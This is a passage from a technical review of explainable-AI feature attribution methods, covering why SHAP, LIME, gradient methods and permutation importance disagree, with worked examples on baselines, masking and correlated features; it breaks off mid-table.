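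When participants saw a disagreement, the researchers asked them which explanation they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in only 7.0 per cent. In 38 per cent of all cases they answered "it depends", sometimes because they wanted to see the defendant's actual feature values or ask an expert.

About a third of the reasons participants gave for choosing a method concerned its theory or publication date, such as newer methods being better. Another third were that the explanation matched their intuition, and 23 per cent were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Some participants chose KernelSHAP because they knew it better. Few of these reasons depend on whether the explanation accurately describes the model.

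Choosing the more intuitive explanation can also hide a model's faults. LIME's explanation of a newsgroup classifier was useful because it showed the classifier relying on an implausible word, "Posting". In the user study, one participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, and thought this could indicate biased data. Someone who rejected that explanation as implausible would have missed a reason to investigate the model.

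The researchers also asked how participants handled disagreements in their own work. Of the 19 who answered, 14 had encountered them. Seven of the 14 used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or one with good documentation. Five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and one of them wrote, "there is no clear answer to me". The other two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was. The paper's headline figure, that 86 per cent of practitioners use ad hoc rules or are unsure, therefore comes from 12 of these 14 people.

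### Results from other models and fields

A year before this study, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, had found low agreement between explanation methods for language models. Jain and Wallace had helped start the practice of judging attention weights by how well they correlate with established attribution methods. In response, Neely and colleagues asked whether the established methods agreed with each other. They compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP on 500 examples from each of five text datasets.

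They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between methods was 0.27, so they agreed on the order of about 63 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The average was 0.43 for an LSTM but only 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. On DistilBERT, the average τ between an attention-based score and the other methods was 0.17, slightly higher than the average among those other methods. Low agreement was therefore no reason to single out attention as a bad explanation. Even the two approximations of SHAP had an average τ of only 0.28 with each other, so two analysts who both report "SHAP values" may rank the words quite differently.

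In *Explainable News Summarization*, Aswani and Shetty (2024) applied four of Krishna and colleagues' measures to models that summarise news. They scored each sentence of 500 BBC articles and 500 longer articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. On the BBC articles, attention had a rank correlation of 0.64 with DeepLIFT but only 0.10 with LIME. Agreement was generally lower on the longer articles.

They then tried to reduce the disagreement by dividing each article into groups of related sentences and explaining each group separately. On the longer articles, the share of top-four sentences that attention and a gradient-based version of SHAP had in common rose from 0.33 to 0.67. But a group has fewer sentences than an article, so two top-four lists would overlap more even if they were chosen at random. The rank correlations did not improve, and the one between attention and DeepLIFT on the BBC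 articles fell to 0.43.

For credit models, SHAP and LIME often agree on most of the important features but not on their order. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), the two methods shared eight of their top ten features for a credit risk model. Kendall's τ for those eight was 0.43, which could arise by chance with so few features. Home ownership ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. The paper warns against averaging two such rankings, because the result may reflect how the analyst rescaled the scores. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found less overlap for tree-based models on the German Credit dataset. Three versions of SHAP had the same top ten features, and LIME shared six of those.

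Medical studies have found both high and low agreement between explanation methods. For five models that predict the stage of hepatitis C, *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* found that SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five features. The average was 4.0 for a random forest and 2.5 for logistic regression. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, and no two of them had a rank correlation above 0.11. But permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on each feature, so it can legitimately differ from scores that explain predictions.

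*Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, a study of models that infer where a person is looking from electrical signals around the eyes, found much higher agreement for three tree ensembles, with rank correlations between SHAP and LIME of 0.72 to 0.83. For a single decision tree, the correlation was only 0.24. A simple model had the lowest agreement in both this study and the one on hepatitis, which is evidence against a general rule that disagreement grows with model complexity.

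Even for the same explanations, the choice of measure can change which methods seem closest. *A lightweight hybrid deep learning approach for fashion mnist classification* compared heatmaps for 200 small pictures of clothing:

| Methods | Rank correlation over all pixels | Overlap of the top 10% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and LIME | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Integrated Gradients and SHAP | 0.37 | 0.34 |
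| LIME and SHAP | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Integrated Gradients is closer to LIME by the first measure and to SHAP by the second. Random heatmaps would have a top-pixel overlap of about 0.10, and all three pairs exceed that.

Methods that trace predictions to training examples disagree too. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared several of them on language models. Methods based on gradients tended to rank training examples similarly, but their rankings had almost no correlation with those of methods based on embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent texts.

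### Noise and different questions

Some of the measured disagreement between two methods may come from random variation in one method's results. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's across repeated runs of the same explanation. It also found that replacing exact numbers with ranges, such as age bands, while keeping the random seed fixed changed LIME's ranking less than rerunning LIME on the original data with a different seed. A study that runs each method only once cannot separate this random variation from a real difference between methods.

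An analyst can still use disagreement to decide what to check. *XALIGN* (2026) describes a visual tool that compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME over different ranges of a feature's values. On the German Credit dataset, all three methods showed similar patterns for the loan's length and size. Where the methods differ, the paper recommends looking more closely before acting on a prediction, because the model may have little data there or may combine features in a complicated way. The paper does not treat agreement as proof that an explanation is correct.

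Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only if the methods are meant to calculate the same quantity, using the same baseline and altering the input in the same way. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and score the same features. By this standard, the low agreement between plain gradients and KernelSHAP is unsurprising. In the user study, one participant declined to choose between two explanations because the methods had different interpretations. The participant wrote that the choice depended on whether they wanted to compare the defendant with a baseline or understand how the model behaved for very similar inputs.

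## Different neighbourhoods and reference points

Much of the conflict that Krishna and colleagues found between pairs of gradient methods follows from how the methods work. Each method examines the model over a neighbourhood, a range of inputs near the one it explains. Many also compare the model's prediction for that input with its prediction for a reference input. Two methods that use different neighbourhoods or references can give different scores without either being wrong.

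### One scheme for eight methods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods all do what LIME does openly, which is to fit a simple model to the black box near one input. The general form is

g* = argmin over g in G of E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

Here f is the black box, x₀ is the input and G is a family of simple models. The random change ξ turns the input into an altered copy, and the distribution of ξ defines the neighbourhood. The loss ℓ measures how badly a model g in G imitates f on one altered copy, and E averages this loss over all such copies. A loss is valid only if this average is zero exactly when g matches f throughout the neighbourhood.

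In all eight methods g is linear, and its weights are the scores. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss:

| Method | Altered copies of the input | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | almost identical to the input | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | input plus Gaussian noise | slopes |
| C-LIME | input plus Gaussian noise | predictions |
| Gradient times input | whole input scaled by a factor just below 1 | slopes |
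| Integrated Gradients | whole input scaled by a random factor between 0 and 1 | slopes |
| LIME | random features set to zero, with closer copies counting more | predictions |
| KernelSHAP | random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | predictions |
| Occlusion | one feature at a time set to zero | changes in the prediction |

C-LIME is a version of LIME for numerical features, and occlusion simply records how much the prediction changes when each feature is removed.

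The gradient methods also belong here, though less obviously. Their loss is the squared difference between the slopes of f and g. Because g is linear, it has the same slope w everywhere, and the w with the smallest average squared distance from a set of slopes is their mean. If the copies are made by adding Gaussian noise, the best w is the average slope of f over those copies, which is SmoothGrad. As the noise shrinks to zero, w becomes the plain gradient. Scaling the input by factors between 0 and 1 produces copies on the straight line from zero to the input, and the same reasoning gives Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero.

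Han and colleagues checked these results on 100 test cases for a neural network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features. For each of seven methods, fitting the linear model directly gave nearly the same scores as standard software. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar scores to each other, and the other five methods formed a second group.

Several well-known methods fall outside the scheme. DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, so its scores cannot depend only on how the function behaves near the input. Han and colleagues exclude guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM on the grounds that their scores do not depend on the model being explained. The evidence is strong for guided backpropagation, but Sarpong and Commey list the Grad-CAM results as mixed. A safer reason to exclude Grad-CAM is that its heatmap depends on a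 chosen internal layer, which can differ between networks that compute the same function.

### Correct calculations with opposite signs

A function of one variable is enough to produce a conflict. Take f(x) = x³ − 3x at x = 0.5. Its slope is 3x² − 3, so the function falls between −1 and 1 and rises on either side. The methods give these slopes:

| Method | Range of x examined | Slope |
|---|---|---|
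| Plain gradient | 0.5 only | −2.25 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 0 to 0.5 | −2.75 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of standard deviation 0.5 | mostly −0.5 to 1.5 | −1.50 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of standard deviation 1 | mostly −1.5 to 2.5 | +0.75 |

Integrated Gradients multiplies its slope by the distance from the baseline, 0.5, to give a score of −1.375, which equals the change in output between 0 and 0.5. For noise of standard deviation σ, SmoothGrad's average slope is −2.25 + 3σ². This becomes positive once σ exceeds about 0.87, because enough noisy copies then land on the steep rising parts of the curve to outweigh those on the falling part.

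All four numbers are correct, and each is useful for a different purpose. The gradient correctly indicates that the output will fall if x can be raised only to 0.6, but raising x to 2 would increase the output from −1.375 to 2.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues prove that no simple explanation of a complicated model can be accurate in every neighbourhood. They first define the distance between the black box and the family of simple models:

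d(f, G) = min over g in G of max over x of the loss between f and g at x

Here d is the largest error of the best simple model when that model has to cover all inputs at once. For the cubic, let x range from −2 to 2, let G be all straight lines and let the loss be the absolute error. The best line is the flat line at zero. Its largest error is 2, so d is 2.

According to the theorem, if an explanation g* fits f closely in one neighbourhood of x₀, its largest error in some other neighbourhood of x₀ is at least d(f, G).

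The proof constructs this neighbourhood by taking the line segment from x₀ to the input where g* is most wrong. The error there is at least d, because d is the smallest worst-case error of any model in G. In the example, the gradient at 0.5 gives the line −0.25 − 2.25x, which is nearly perfect close to 0.5. At x = 2 it predicts −4.75, while the true value is 2. The error is 6.75, so the explanation fails on the neighbourhood from 0.5 to 2.

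The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The neighbourhood where the explanation fails may consist of inputs that never occur, such as borrowers with impossible records. If the black box is itself linear, d is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. Nor does it establish how often two methods will disagree in practice. Still, it means nobody can identify the best explanation of a nonlinear model without first specifying which inputs the explanation should cover.

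### How the reference changes the ranking

Methods can rank features differently even when the model is linear. Suppose the predicted risk of default rises by 3 points for each late payment and by 0.5 points for each percentage point of credit in use. An applicant has four late payments and uses 53 per cent of the available credit, while the average borrower has one late payment and uses 43 per cent.

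| Explanation | Late payments | Credit in use |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 0.5 |
| Contribution compared with zero | 12 | 26.5 |
| Contribution compared with the average borrower | 9 | 5 |

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero both produce the second row. Integrated Gradients with the average borrower as its baseline produces the third. Credit use is the main reason only in the second row, because the comparison with zero counts the whole 53 per cent, although hardly anyone uses none of their credit. The gradient also depends on units. If the bank recorded credit use as 0.53 instead of 53 per cent, the gradient for credit use would be 50 instead of 0.5.

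In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) conclude that disagreement is "mainly caused by different baselines". They trained neural networks on simulated data in which they knew each feature's effect on each case. For every feature, they measured the correlation between its scores and its true effects across 1,000 test cases. In a linear model, changing the baseline adds the same amount to all of a feature's scores, which leaves this correlation unchanged but can reorder the features within a single explanation. By this measure, most methods that divide up the prediction agreed well with the true effects, provided the researchers had centred numerical features on zero. Gradient times input and similar methods did worse when the effects were nonlinear.

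The plain gradient and SmoothGrad failed this test because they measure sensitivity instead of contributions. In another simulation, 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, and the researchers checked whether each method ranked those 10 highest. For linear effects, the plain gradient was nearly perfect and did better than several methods that had passed the first test. But the simulated features were uncorrelated and did not interact, so these results cannot show how much of the disagreement on real data comes from baselines.

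### Black, blurred and sampled baselines

Choosing a reference is harder for images, because no image represents missing input. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examine the options for Integrated Gradients in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. A pixel that matches the baseline always gets a score of zero, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With the usual black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale therefore cannot count as evidence for the label "killer whale".

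A simple model illustrates how credit is assigned to parts of an image. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the whale score is 2 × (brightness of the eye patch) − 2 × (brightness of the back). A whale with a white patch and a black back scores 2.

| Baseline | Score of the black back | Score of the white patch |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0 | 2 |
| White image | 2 | 0 |
| Mid-grey image | 1 | 1 |

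Every row adds up to 2, so the completeness check cannot tell these baselines apart.

If the baseline is a blurred copy of the photograph, the heatmap emphasises edges and fine texture, where the two images differ most, and assigns little importance to smooth areas. A baseline of random noise has the same problem as a black one, because any pixel that happens to match the baseline is assigned no importance. Averaging over many random baselines removes these gaps. Expected gradients instead averages over baselines drawn from the training images. The heatmap then shows how the photograph differs from others in the dataset, so changing the dataset would change the heatmap.

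The same problem arises with tabular data. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a medical model with blood sugar as a feature. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, so zero is not a neutral baseline, though it may look like one. If a patient did have that level, Integrated Gradients with this baseline would attribute none of the high predicted risk to blood sugar.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines by removing the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images and recording how far the network's output fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines, but the blurred baseline did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring them. They did not name a best baseline, partly because the test also requires replacing the removed pixels with something.

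Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that this problem affects even linear models. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the related method RISE give the best possible rankings if the test sets features to zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do so if it adds random noise to them. The loan example shows why the best ranking depends on the test. Setting credit use to zero changes the predicted risk by 26.5 points, compared with 12 for late payments. But adding one unit to each feature changes the risk by 0.5 points for credit use and 3 for late payments. Han and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with neural networks.

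### Flood maps from radar images

Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied how the replacement affects explanations of a neural network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images. They trained the network on 60 per cent of a set of about 450 hand-labelled images from 11 floods. To explain a flood map, they altered one patch of the image at a time and measured how far the predicted probability of water fell across the rest of the flooded area. The score is positive if the patch supported the prediction of water and negative if it counted against it.

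One study varied the size of the patches (8, 32 or 128 pixels across) and their shape (squares or segments that followed the outlines in the image). It also tested five replacements for each patch: the lowest value in the image channel, the average value of land, a random value typical of the surrounding area, a patch from another image, and the patch's own pixels in shuffled order.

The replacements sometimes reversed the signs. In one group of images, mostly of wide rivers and other large areas of water, three of them gave these results:

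| Replacement | Typical score of water | Typical score of land |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value | positive | positive, and higher than for water |
| Average land value | positive | negative |
| Shuffled pixels | negative | positive |

Water appears dark in radar images, so replacing a patch of land with the lowest value creates something like a false lake. This disturbs the network's prediction elsewhere, which makes the land look important. Shuffling a patch keeps its brightness but destroys its structure, so in most images it mainly highlighted shorelines. The other two replacements gave maps similar to those for the average land value, probably because land dominates the dataset and so most random values and patches resemble land.

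Patch size also affected the scores. A patch 128 pixels across covers a sixteenth of the image and can include both a river and its banks, so its single score mixes their effects. Smaller patches gave more detailed maps but lower scores, because each one changed less of the image.

Schlegel and Hänsch then tested the maps on 44 images by deleting the highest-scoring regions first. They tracked the Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and actual water and equals 1 for a perfect match. For the images in the table, deleting regions in the order given by the lowest-value maps had little effect on the score until about 70 per cent of the regions were gone. With the maps based on the average land value, the score fell to about 0.3 within the first 30 per cent. This suggests that the second set of maps better identified what the network relied on.

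However, the deletion test also replaced water with the average value of land, which may favour maps made in the same way. The researchers first tried replacing regions with random noise, but the network identified the noise as water. No replacement gave the most faithful maps for every kind of image. Differences between groups of images are less reliable than those within a group, because the researchers formed the groups partly from the scores of one replacement.

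### When two methods are really in conflict

Sarpong and Commey propose four steps before anyone reports that two methods disagree:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output, such as a probability or a log-odds score, and use the same features.
2. Compare how they define the prediction when some features are unknown, and which baselines they use.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by running it again with many more samples or steps.
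4. Report a disagreement only if everything in the first three steps matches.

In the cubic example, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients fail the second step because only Integrated Gradients has a baseline. The third step would show whether too few samples caused the low agreement that Neely and colleagues found between two approximations of SHAP.

Some conflicts remain even after these checks. In the earlier bicycle workshop example, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value divided the credit differently, although both calculations were exact and used the same output and baseline. Under the four steps, this would count as a disagreement. But under Sarpong and Commey's broader principle, a disagreement is informative only if the methods also share a path from the baseline to the input. These two methods use different paths, so by that standard their disagreement reflects how the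 methods differ rather than anything about the workshop.

They also offer a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes feature attributions. Three items define the question: the model and its output, what counts as a feature, and the baseline. Four describe the method: how it treats absent features, its path or sampling scheme, the axioms it satisfies, and its approximation error. The last three concern evidence: whether the scores change when the model's weights are randomised, how faithful or stable the scores are, and which known weaknesses apply. In a sample report on a credit model with 14 features, the baseline is a set of 1,000 training records, and the last item is a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71.

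Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on a baseline a fault only if researchers hide the baseline or present their result as the only correct one. The checklist is a proposal, not an accepted standard, but an auditor could use a report that follows it to reproduce a bank's explanations. The report would be less useful to an applicant the bank has refused, who needs to know which of several well-documented explanations to act on.

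### Model recovery

Han and colleagues suggest choosing a method by a test they call model recovery. If the black box is as simple as the explanation, the explanation should reproduce it exactly. For the linear loan model, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass because they return the weights, 3 and 0.5. The other five methods fail because they return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, which gives 12 and 26.5. A small change to the loss that removes this multiplication would let Integrated Gradients and gradient times input pass.

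Methods that set features to zero can also miss a feature's local effect. The function sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so changing x from 1 to 0 leaves the output the same, although the slope at 1 is about −3.1. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or C-LIME for continuous features, and LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion for binary features. They consider none of the eight methods suitable for features with several separate values, such as the number of late payments. A loan record usually contains all three kinds of feature, so the recommendation does not identify one method for it.

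Koenen and Wright use the opposite standard. For a linear model, they expect an ideal attribution to be proportional to the weight times the feature's value, so they treat the plain gradient as unsuitable for attributing a prediction. The two standards fit different purposes. An engineer who wants to know how the model works needs the weights, while an applicant who wants to know what raised their predicted risk needs each feature's contribution.

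Model recovery also does not determine which neighbourhood to use. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad both satisfy it, yet they gave slopes of −2.25 and +0.75 for the same cubic. Han and colleagues accept that users still have to choose the neighbourhood that suits their situation. An applicant who could halve their card balance needs an explanation that covers a change of that size, but the gradient describes only very small changes around their current balance.

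## Correlated and interacting features

Two methods can give different scores for the same output, even with the same reference data and enough samples. Fumagalli and colleagues trace such differences to two choices: what a method substitutes for features it treats as absent, and how it divides up the joint effects of several features. The first choice matters most when features are correlated, and the second matters when they interact.

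### Filling in absent features

Masking is the rule for choosing what replaces the features that a method treats as absent. As in the Shapley formula, let v(S) be the prediction when only the features in S are known. There are three common rules:

| Masking | Definition of v(S) | Source of the absent values |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | f(x_S, b) | one fixed reference record b |
| Marginal | E[f(x_S, X_rest)] | random borrowers |
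| Conditional | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | random borrowers who share the known features |

Suppose an applicant uses 90 per cent of the available credit, and an explanation method treats the number of late payments as unknown. Marginal masking fills in that number using all borrowers, while conditional masking uses only borrowers with similar credit use. The average borrower has one late payment, but borrowers who use about 90 per cent of their credit average three. If each late payment adds 3 points to the predicted risk, conditional masking gives a prediction 6 points higher than marginal masking does. A method that measures what credit use reveals by itself would add those 6 points to the score for credit use, although the model adds them for late payments.

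If the features are independent, marginal and conditional masking give the same result, because knowing one feature doesn't help predict the others. If the model is also linear, both match baseline masking that uses each feature's average as its baseline.

### Sharing joint effects

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), a statistical technique with roots in the 1940s, splits a model into a constant, a component for each feature, a component for each pair, and so on up to all the features together:

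f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

The component for a set S is whatever its features add jointly, beyond what smaller sets already account for:

f_S(x) = v(S) − Σ f_T(x), summed over all smaller sets T inside S, including the empty set

These are the same pieces that gave the Shapley value earlier, when each piece belonged to one coalition. Since the components come from v, they depend on the masking rule. Fumagalli and colleagues define three ways to turn them into a score for feature i:

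| Effect | Definition | Share of each joint component |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | v(i alone) − v(nothing) | none |
| Partial | Shapley value | an equal share for each feature involved |
| Full | v(everything) − v(everything except i) | all of it |

For the earlier applicant with a low income and high debts, income has a pure effect of 30 percentage points, a Shapley value of 40 and a full effect of 50. Computing a pure or full effect takes two values of v, while computing an exact Shapley value can take 2^d values for d features.

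Many familiar methods correspond to one masking rule and one type of effect. Some of them explain single predictions and others measure importance over a dataset, but the same two choices apply to both:

| Masking | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | ArchAttribute | baseline SHAP | occlusion |
| Marginal | partial dependence | KernelSHAP | permutation importance |
| Conditional | M plot | SHAP as Lundberg and Lee defined it | conditional permutation importance |

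ArchAttribute inserts a feature or group of features into the baseline record and measures the change in the prediction. An M plot averages the predictions for people who actually have each value, the approach Friedman rejected for partial dependence. Conditional permutation importance shuffles a feature only among people whose other features are similar. LIME and several gradient methods fit this scheme only partly, because LIME also weights inputs by distance and the gradient methods use slopes.

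A feature's score can change sign depending on which type of effect is measured. Fumagalli and colleagues explained how a language model rated the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The model gave it 0.81 on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The word "but" had a negative pure effect, yet its Shapley value and full effect were positive. The word lowered the rating by itself but raised it in combination with "bad" and with "enjoyable".

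### One prediction, six sets of scores

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, use a small model to separate the two causes of disagreement:

f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄

X₁ follows a standard normal distribution. X₂ and X₃ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and X₄ is normal with a mean of X₃ and a standard deviation of 1. X₁ and X₂ interact in the formula but are independent, while X₃ and X₄ are correlated but do not interact. The average prediction is 0, and the prediction for the input (1, 1, 1, 2) is 3 + 1 + 4 = 8, so an explanation has to account for a difference of 8.

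Under marginal masking, if only X₁ is known, X₂ averages zero and so does the product, so the prediction stays at 0 and the pure effect of X₁ is 0. If everything except X₁ is known, the prediction is 0 + 1 + 4 = 5, so the full effect of X₁ is 8 − 5 = 3. The Shapley value splits this 3 equally between X₁ and X₂, giving 1.5 to each. X₃ and X₄ have no joint component, so X₃ scores 1 and X₄ scores 4 whichever effect the analyst chooses.

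Conditional masking does not change the scores of X₁ and X₂, which are independent of each other and of the other features. But learning that X₃ is 1 also raises the expected value of X₄ from 0 to 1. The prediction given X₃ alone is 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, so the pure effect of X₃ is 3.

The full effect of X₃ depends on how well someone could guess it from X₄. A value of x₄ is e^(2x₄) times as likely when X₃ is +1 as when it is −1, and both values of X₃ are equally common to begin with. This gives

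E[X₃ given X₄ = x₄] = (e^(2x₄) − 1) / (e^(2x₄) + 1) = tanh(x₄)

For x₄ = 2, the expected value is 0.964. Without X₃, the prediction is therefore 3 + 0.964 + 4 = 7.964, and the full effect of X₃ is only 0.036. In the Shapley calculation, X₃ joins before X₄ in half of the orderings, so its score is (3 + 0.036)/2 = 1.518.

The same steps give the scores for X₄. Its pure effect is 4 + 0.964 = 4.964. Without X₄, the prediction is 3 + 1 + 2 × 1 = 6, so its full effect is 2, and its Shapley value is 3.482.

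| Masking and effect | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, pure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Marginal, Shapley | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Marginal, full | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Conditional, pure | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.96 | 7.96 |
| Conditional, Shapley | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.52 | 3.48 | 8 |
| Conditional, full | 3 | 3 | 0.04 | 2 | 8.04 |

X₃ ranks second of the four features by its conditional pure effect and last by its conditional full effect. Every row is correct, but the rows measure different things. Learning X₃ first would change someone's expectation by 3 points, learning it last would change it by 0.04 points, and replacing it with a random value inside the model would change the output by 1 point on average.

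Correlation can also look like an interaction. Under conditional masking, knowing both X₃ and X₄ gives a prediction of 5, while their pure effects are 3 and 4.964. Their joint component is therefore 5 − 3 − 4.964 = −2.964, even though the model only adds the two features together. This component is negative because each feature partly predicts the other, so their pure effects count the shared information twice.

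### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about which masking rule is right. Marginal masking can combine one person's age with another's credit history, producing a 25-year-old with a 30-year-old credit file. The training data contain no such person, so the model's prediction may be arbitrary. Conditional masking avoids these impossible combinations but can assign importance to features that the model ignores.

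Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where the two features always have the same value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), the prediction is 0.5 above average. Conditional masking gives each feature a Shapley value of 0.25, because knowing either one is enough to determine the output. Marginal masking gives 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

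One argument for marginal masking is causal. The numbers entered into a model cause its output. Typing a different income into a bank's program does not change the number in the debt field, even if people with higher incomes tend to have different debts. To find the effect of the income field, an analyst should therefore change it and leave the other fields with their usual distribution. This argument needs no assumptions about how income affects debt in borrowers' lives.

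Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP was conceptually wrong, but that the software gave the right answer because it used marginal draws as an approximation. They wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve the approximation. In tests on simulated data and smartphone motion data, marginal scores were closer than conditional ones to each feature's weight times its distance from the mean. But the tests used linear models, for which marginal Shapley values equal that product. The tests therefore confirm that the two kinds of score differ, but don't provide independent evidence for either.

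Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They consider both versions meaningful, whereas Kumar and colleagues had treated the existence of two versions as a serious problem for Shapley values. Marginal scores credit only the features the model uses, which makes them true to the model. Conditional scores also reflect how features vary together, so they are true to the data.

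In their first test, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal or conditional Shapley values, then set up to ten features to their averages, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. They explain that this is almost guaranteed for a linear model, because the marginal ranking starts with the feature that changes the output most when set to its average. Many applicants also cannot change their features to the average. Still, the test shows how an applicant could waste effort changing a correlated feature that has no effect on the decision.

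Their second test concerned biology, where a researcher might care more about which genes affect the response to a drug than about one particular model. They took real gene-activity measurements from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A lasso model tends to use only one gene from a correlated group, and it may be the wrong one. Conditional Shapley values spread the credit over the group and ranked more of the 40 true genes near the top than marginal values did.

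A different model gave a similar result with less computation. The elastic net, a regression that penalises both the absolute values and the squares of its weights, spreads weight among correlated genes during training. Its marginal Shapley values recovered the true genes about as well as conditional values had with the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. Conditional masking is slow because the analyst has to estimate how every set of features depends on every other. Chen and colleagues simplified this by assuming that the features were multivariate normal.

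The scores can also depend on features the model doesn't use. Using health survey data on 25,535 people, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model that took age, income, blood pressure and waist size as inputs and predicted death within five years. When they added body mass index to the features being explained, conditional masking assigned it some importance and reduced the relative importance of the others, even though it wasn't an input to the model. A bank could use this to check whether its model relies indirectly on a sensitive feature it left out, although Chen and colleagues note that a correlation analysis could also reveal proxies for that feature.

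The same property is a problem for lenders writing refusal letters. US rules require a lender to name factors it actually scored, so a feature with a high conditional score may not be a permissible reason. Marginal masking is safer in this respect, although its scores may still depend on the model's predictions for applicants who could not exist.

### Shuffling and extrapolation

Permutation importance has the same problem, because shuffling one column is a form of marginal masking. Suppose two credit bureaus always agree on a borrower's score, which is −1 or +1 with equal frequency, and the outcome always equals that score. A model that doubles the first bureau's score and subtracts the second's predicts every outcome correctly.

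Shuffling the first score gives half of the borrowers two contradictory scores, a combination that no real borrower has. For example, a borrower whose scores are both −1 may receive a first score of +1, which moves the prediction from −1 to 3. These contradictory records account for the entire rise in average squared error, from 0 to 8. Predicting 0 for everybody without using either score would give an error of only 1, so shuffling greatly overstates the value of the information in the first score.

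Extrapolation means making predictions for inputs unlike the training data. In *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), Hooker, Mentch and Zhou warn that the bias it causes depends on the learning algorithm, the correlations between features and the relationship being learned. An analyst therefore cannot apply one standard correction. The same criticism applies to partial dependence and ICE plots.

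The alternatives all require extra work. An analyst can shuffle or drop the column and then train a new model. Shuffling gives a better statistical comparison because both models have the same number of features. The analyst can also keep the original model and shuffle the column only among similar records, which usually requires a second model to predict the feature from the others.

In the example of the two bureaus, all of these alternatives give each score an importance of 0, because the other score contains the same information. An analyst who deleted every feature with an importance of 0 would delete both scores and lose everything that predicts default. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) warns of this and recommends measuring the importance of groups of correlated features.

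The importance of 8 is still useful to an engineer testing the model's robustness. If the first bureau makes a mistake about a borrower, the contradictory record will actually occur, and the model's prediction will be badly wrong. But the importance could mislead someone asking which information helps to predict default.

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) call importance measures based on unrestricted shuffling flawed and propose three replacements. One measures a model's reliance on a feature given the other features. Another uses knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that preserve their correlations but add no information about the outcome. The third restricts the points at which an ALE plot evaluates the model. Their theoretical and numerical results show that these methods reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

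### Explaining one region at a time

An analyst can look for parts of the data where the choice of explanation method matters less. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) shows that partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance differ only in how they share interactions among features, provided all three use marginal masking, so they agree if the model is additive over the data.

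One of their examples has five independent features between −1 and 1. The model returns x₀ if x₁ is zero or more, and x₂ otherwise. With their definitions, which average the squares of the local scores, the importance of the three features that the model uses works out as follows:

| Method | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ |
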